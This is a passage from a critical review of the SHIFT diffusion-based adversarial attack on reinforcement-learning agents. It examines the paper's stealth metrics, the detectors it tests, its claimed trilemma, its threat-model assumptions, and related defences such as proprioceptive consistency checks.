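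| Shift, 1 pixel | 26.8 | 22.1% | 9.32 | 0.80 | 0.6045 | 0.0741 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% | 1.02 | 0.89 | 0.9990 | 0.0008 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% | 1.05 | 0.84 | 0.9904 | 0.0175 |

SHIFT clearly does more damage than the other attacks compared here, but the evidence does not fully support the paper's claim that it is stealthier on every measure. Its reconstruction error is low partly because the attack adjusts each frame to reduce that error. Its Wasserstein distances are slightly higher than those of one-level noise, and SHIFT-I also does worse than that noise on SSIM and LPIPS.

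SHIFT-O's near-perfect similarity scores are the clearest example of what these measures can miss. In one of the paper's Freeway examples, SHIFT-O adds a car that isn't there. According to LPIPS, its frames are on average closer to the true frames than frames with one grey level of noise are. A person comparing the pictures side by side would spot the extra car but would be very unlikely to see the noise. The victim's action changed on only 22.8% of SHIFT-O's frames, so many of them may barely differ from the true ones, which would raise the average similarity. The measures also average over each picture, and a car that covers 40 pixels takes up just 0.6% of an 84 by 84 frame. LPIPS may follow human judgement quite well for blur or noise and still be a poor guide to whether someone would notice a missing pedestrian. Sun and colleagues didn't test their frames on viewers.

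Sun and colleagues tried some automatic detectors. Two that measure sudden jumps in the Wasserstein distance missed both versions of SHIFT, but they also missed PGD at one grey level and the one-degree rotation. A third, DIRE, which is designed to recognise images made by diffusion models, flagged over 95% of ordinary diffusion frames in Pong and Freeway but under 5% of SHIFT's. The researchers suspect that the push towards low Q-values makes SHIFT's frames less typical of a diffusion model. They trained DIRE on ordinary diffusion frames, so training it on SHIFT's output might give a different result.

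### The trilemma

Sun and colleagues report that each existing attack achieves at most two of three properties: changing the scene, fitting the history, and staying close to the true frames. Small bounded noise achieves the last two but doesn't change the scene. SHIFT-O changes the scene and stays fairly close to the true frames, but a pedestrian who vanishes between two frames doesn't fit the history. SHIFT-I changes the scene and keeps its frames consistent with one another, but they drift far from the true scene.

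They call this trilemma fundamental but leave open whether a better attack could do well on all three. Their definitions don't seem to rule one out. For example, an adversary could show the Pong ball two pixels too high from the serve onwards. The frames would then show a different situation, the ball's flight would be consistent, and the frames would stay close to the true ones, at least until the ball reaches a paddle. It is unclear whether two pixels would be enough to make the victim miss.

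### Who would be fooled

A passenger in the car would see the pedestrian through the windscreen. The attack is hidden only from a person or program that sees nothing but the altered feed. Sun and colleagues accept this weakness in SHIFT-I, which an agent could detect from a single true frame. SHIFT-O has the same weakness at the crossing, even though nearly all of its picture is accurate.

SHIFT's altered frames are therefore imperceptible in the sense that each looks plausible by itself, and the evidence for this comes from software. By design, they are not imperceptible in the sense of still showing the same situation. A wrong action therefore need not mean that the victim misread the frame. A car that drives over a crossing that appears empty is reading its input correctly, so training it to ignore noise will not help.

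The attack requires access to the victim's policy and Q-values, knowledge of every defence in use, a real-time view of the true state, and the ability to collect clean play from the same environment. Sun and colleagues call SHIFT "policy-agnostic" because the diffusion model works against a new victim without retraining, but the guidance in step 3 still uses that victim's own network.

The attack is also slow, taking about 0.2 seconds per frame on the researchers' workstation, ten times as long as ten steps of PGD. The researchers consider this feasible for real-time use, but in that time an Atari agent that decides 15 times a second would make three decisions, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour would travel nearly three metres. An adversary would need faster hardware to keep up with a system that takes more than about five frames a second.

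### Limits other than a pixel budget

*RobustRLlib* (2026), a library and benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, still uses a pixel budget, which it sets at eight grey levels for its CarRacing task.

Bounded noise can also change the scene as the network encodes it. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* describes "state hallucination" attacks on agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. The perturbation stays within an L-infinity budget but shifts the network's internal encoding towards that of another state, so the agent plans from the wrong situation. A person may still see the original scene in the frame. Sun and colleagues' claim that bounded noise barely alters an image's meaning therefore applies only to the picture, not to the network's encoding of it.

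In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) directly limit changes to the situation. Their adversary rearranges a simulated kitchen before the agent starts cooking, and the budget limits the number of individual changes, such as placing an onion on an empty counter. The onion is really there, so this isn't a man-in-the-middle attack. But a similar count could describe SHIFT-O at the crossing as one pedestrian removed, which indicates the danger better than an SSIM of 0.999.

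A defender can also compare the image with something the adversary doesn't control. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) does this for robots that act on camera images and written instructions. It checks the image against the robot's own readings of its position, which it assumes are trustworthy. One attack it considers adds a natural-looking second robot arm to the picture. Defences that examine only the image may miss the arm because it lacks the odd textures they detect. The same check might expose SHIFT-I in a car, since the wheels would not have turned far enough to pass the crossing. It would not expose SHIFT-O, because the car's readings of its own motion contain no information about pedestrians.
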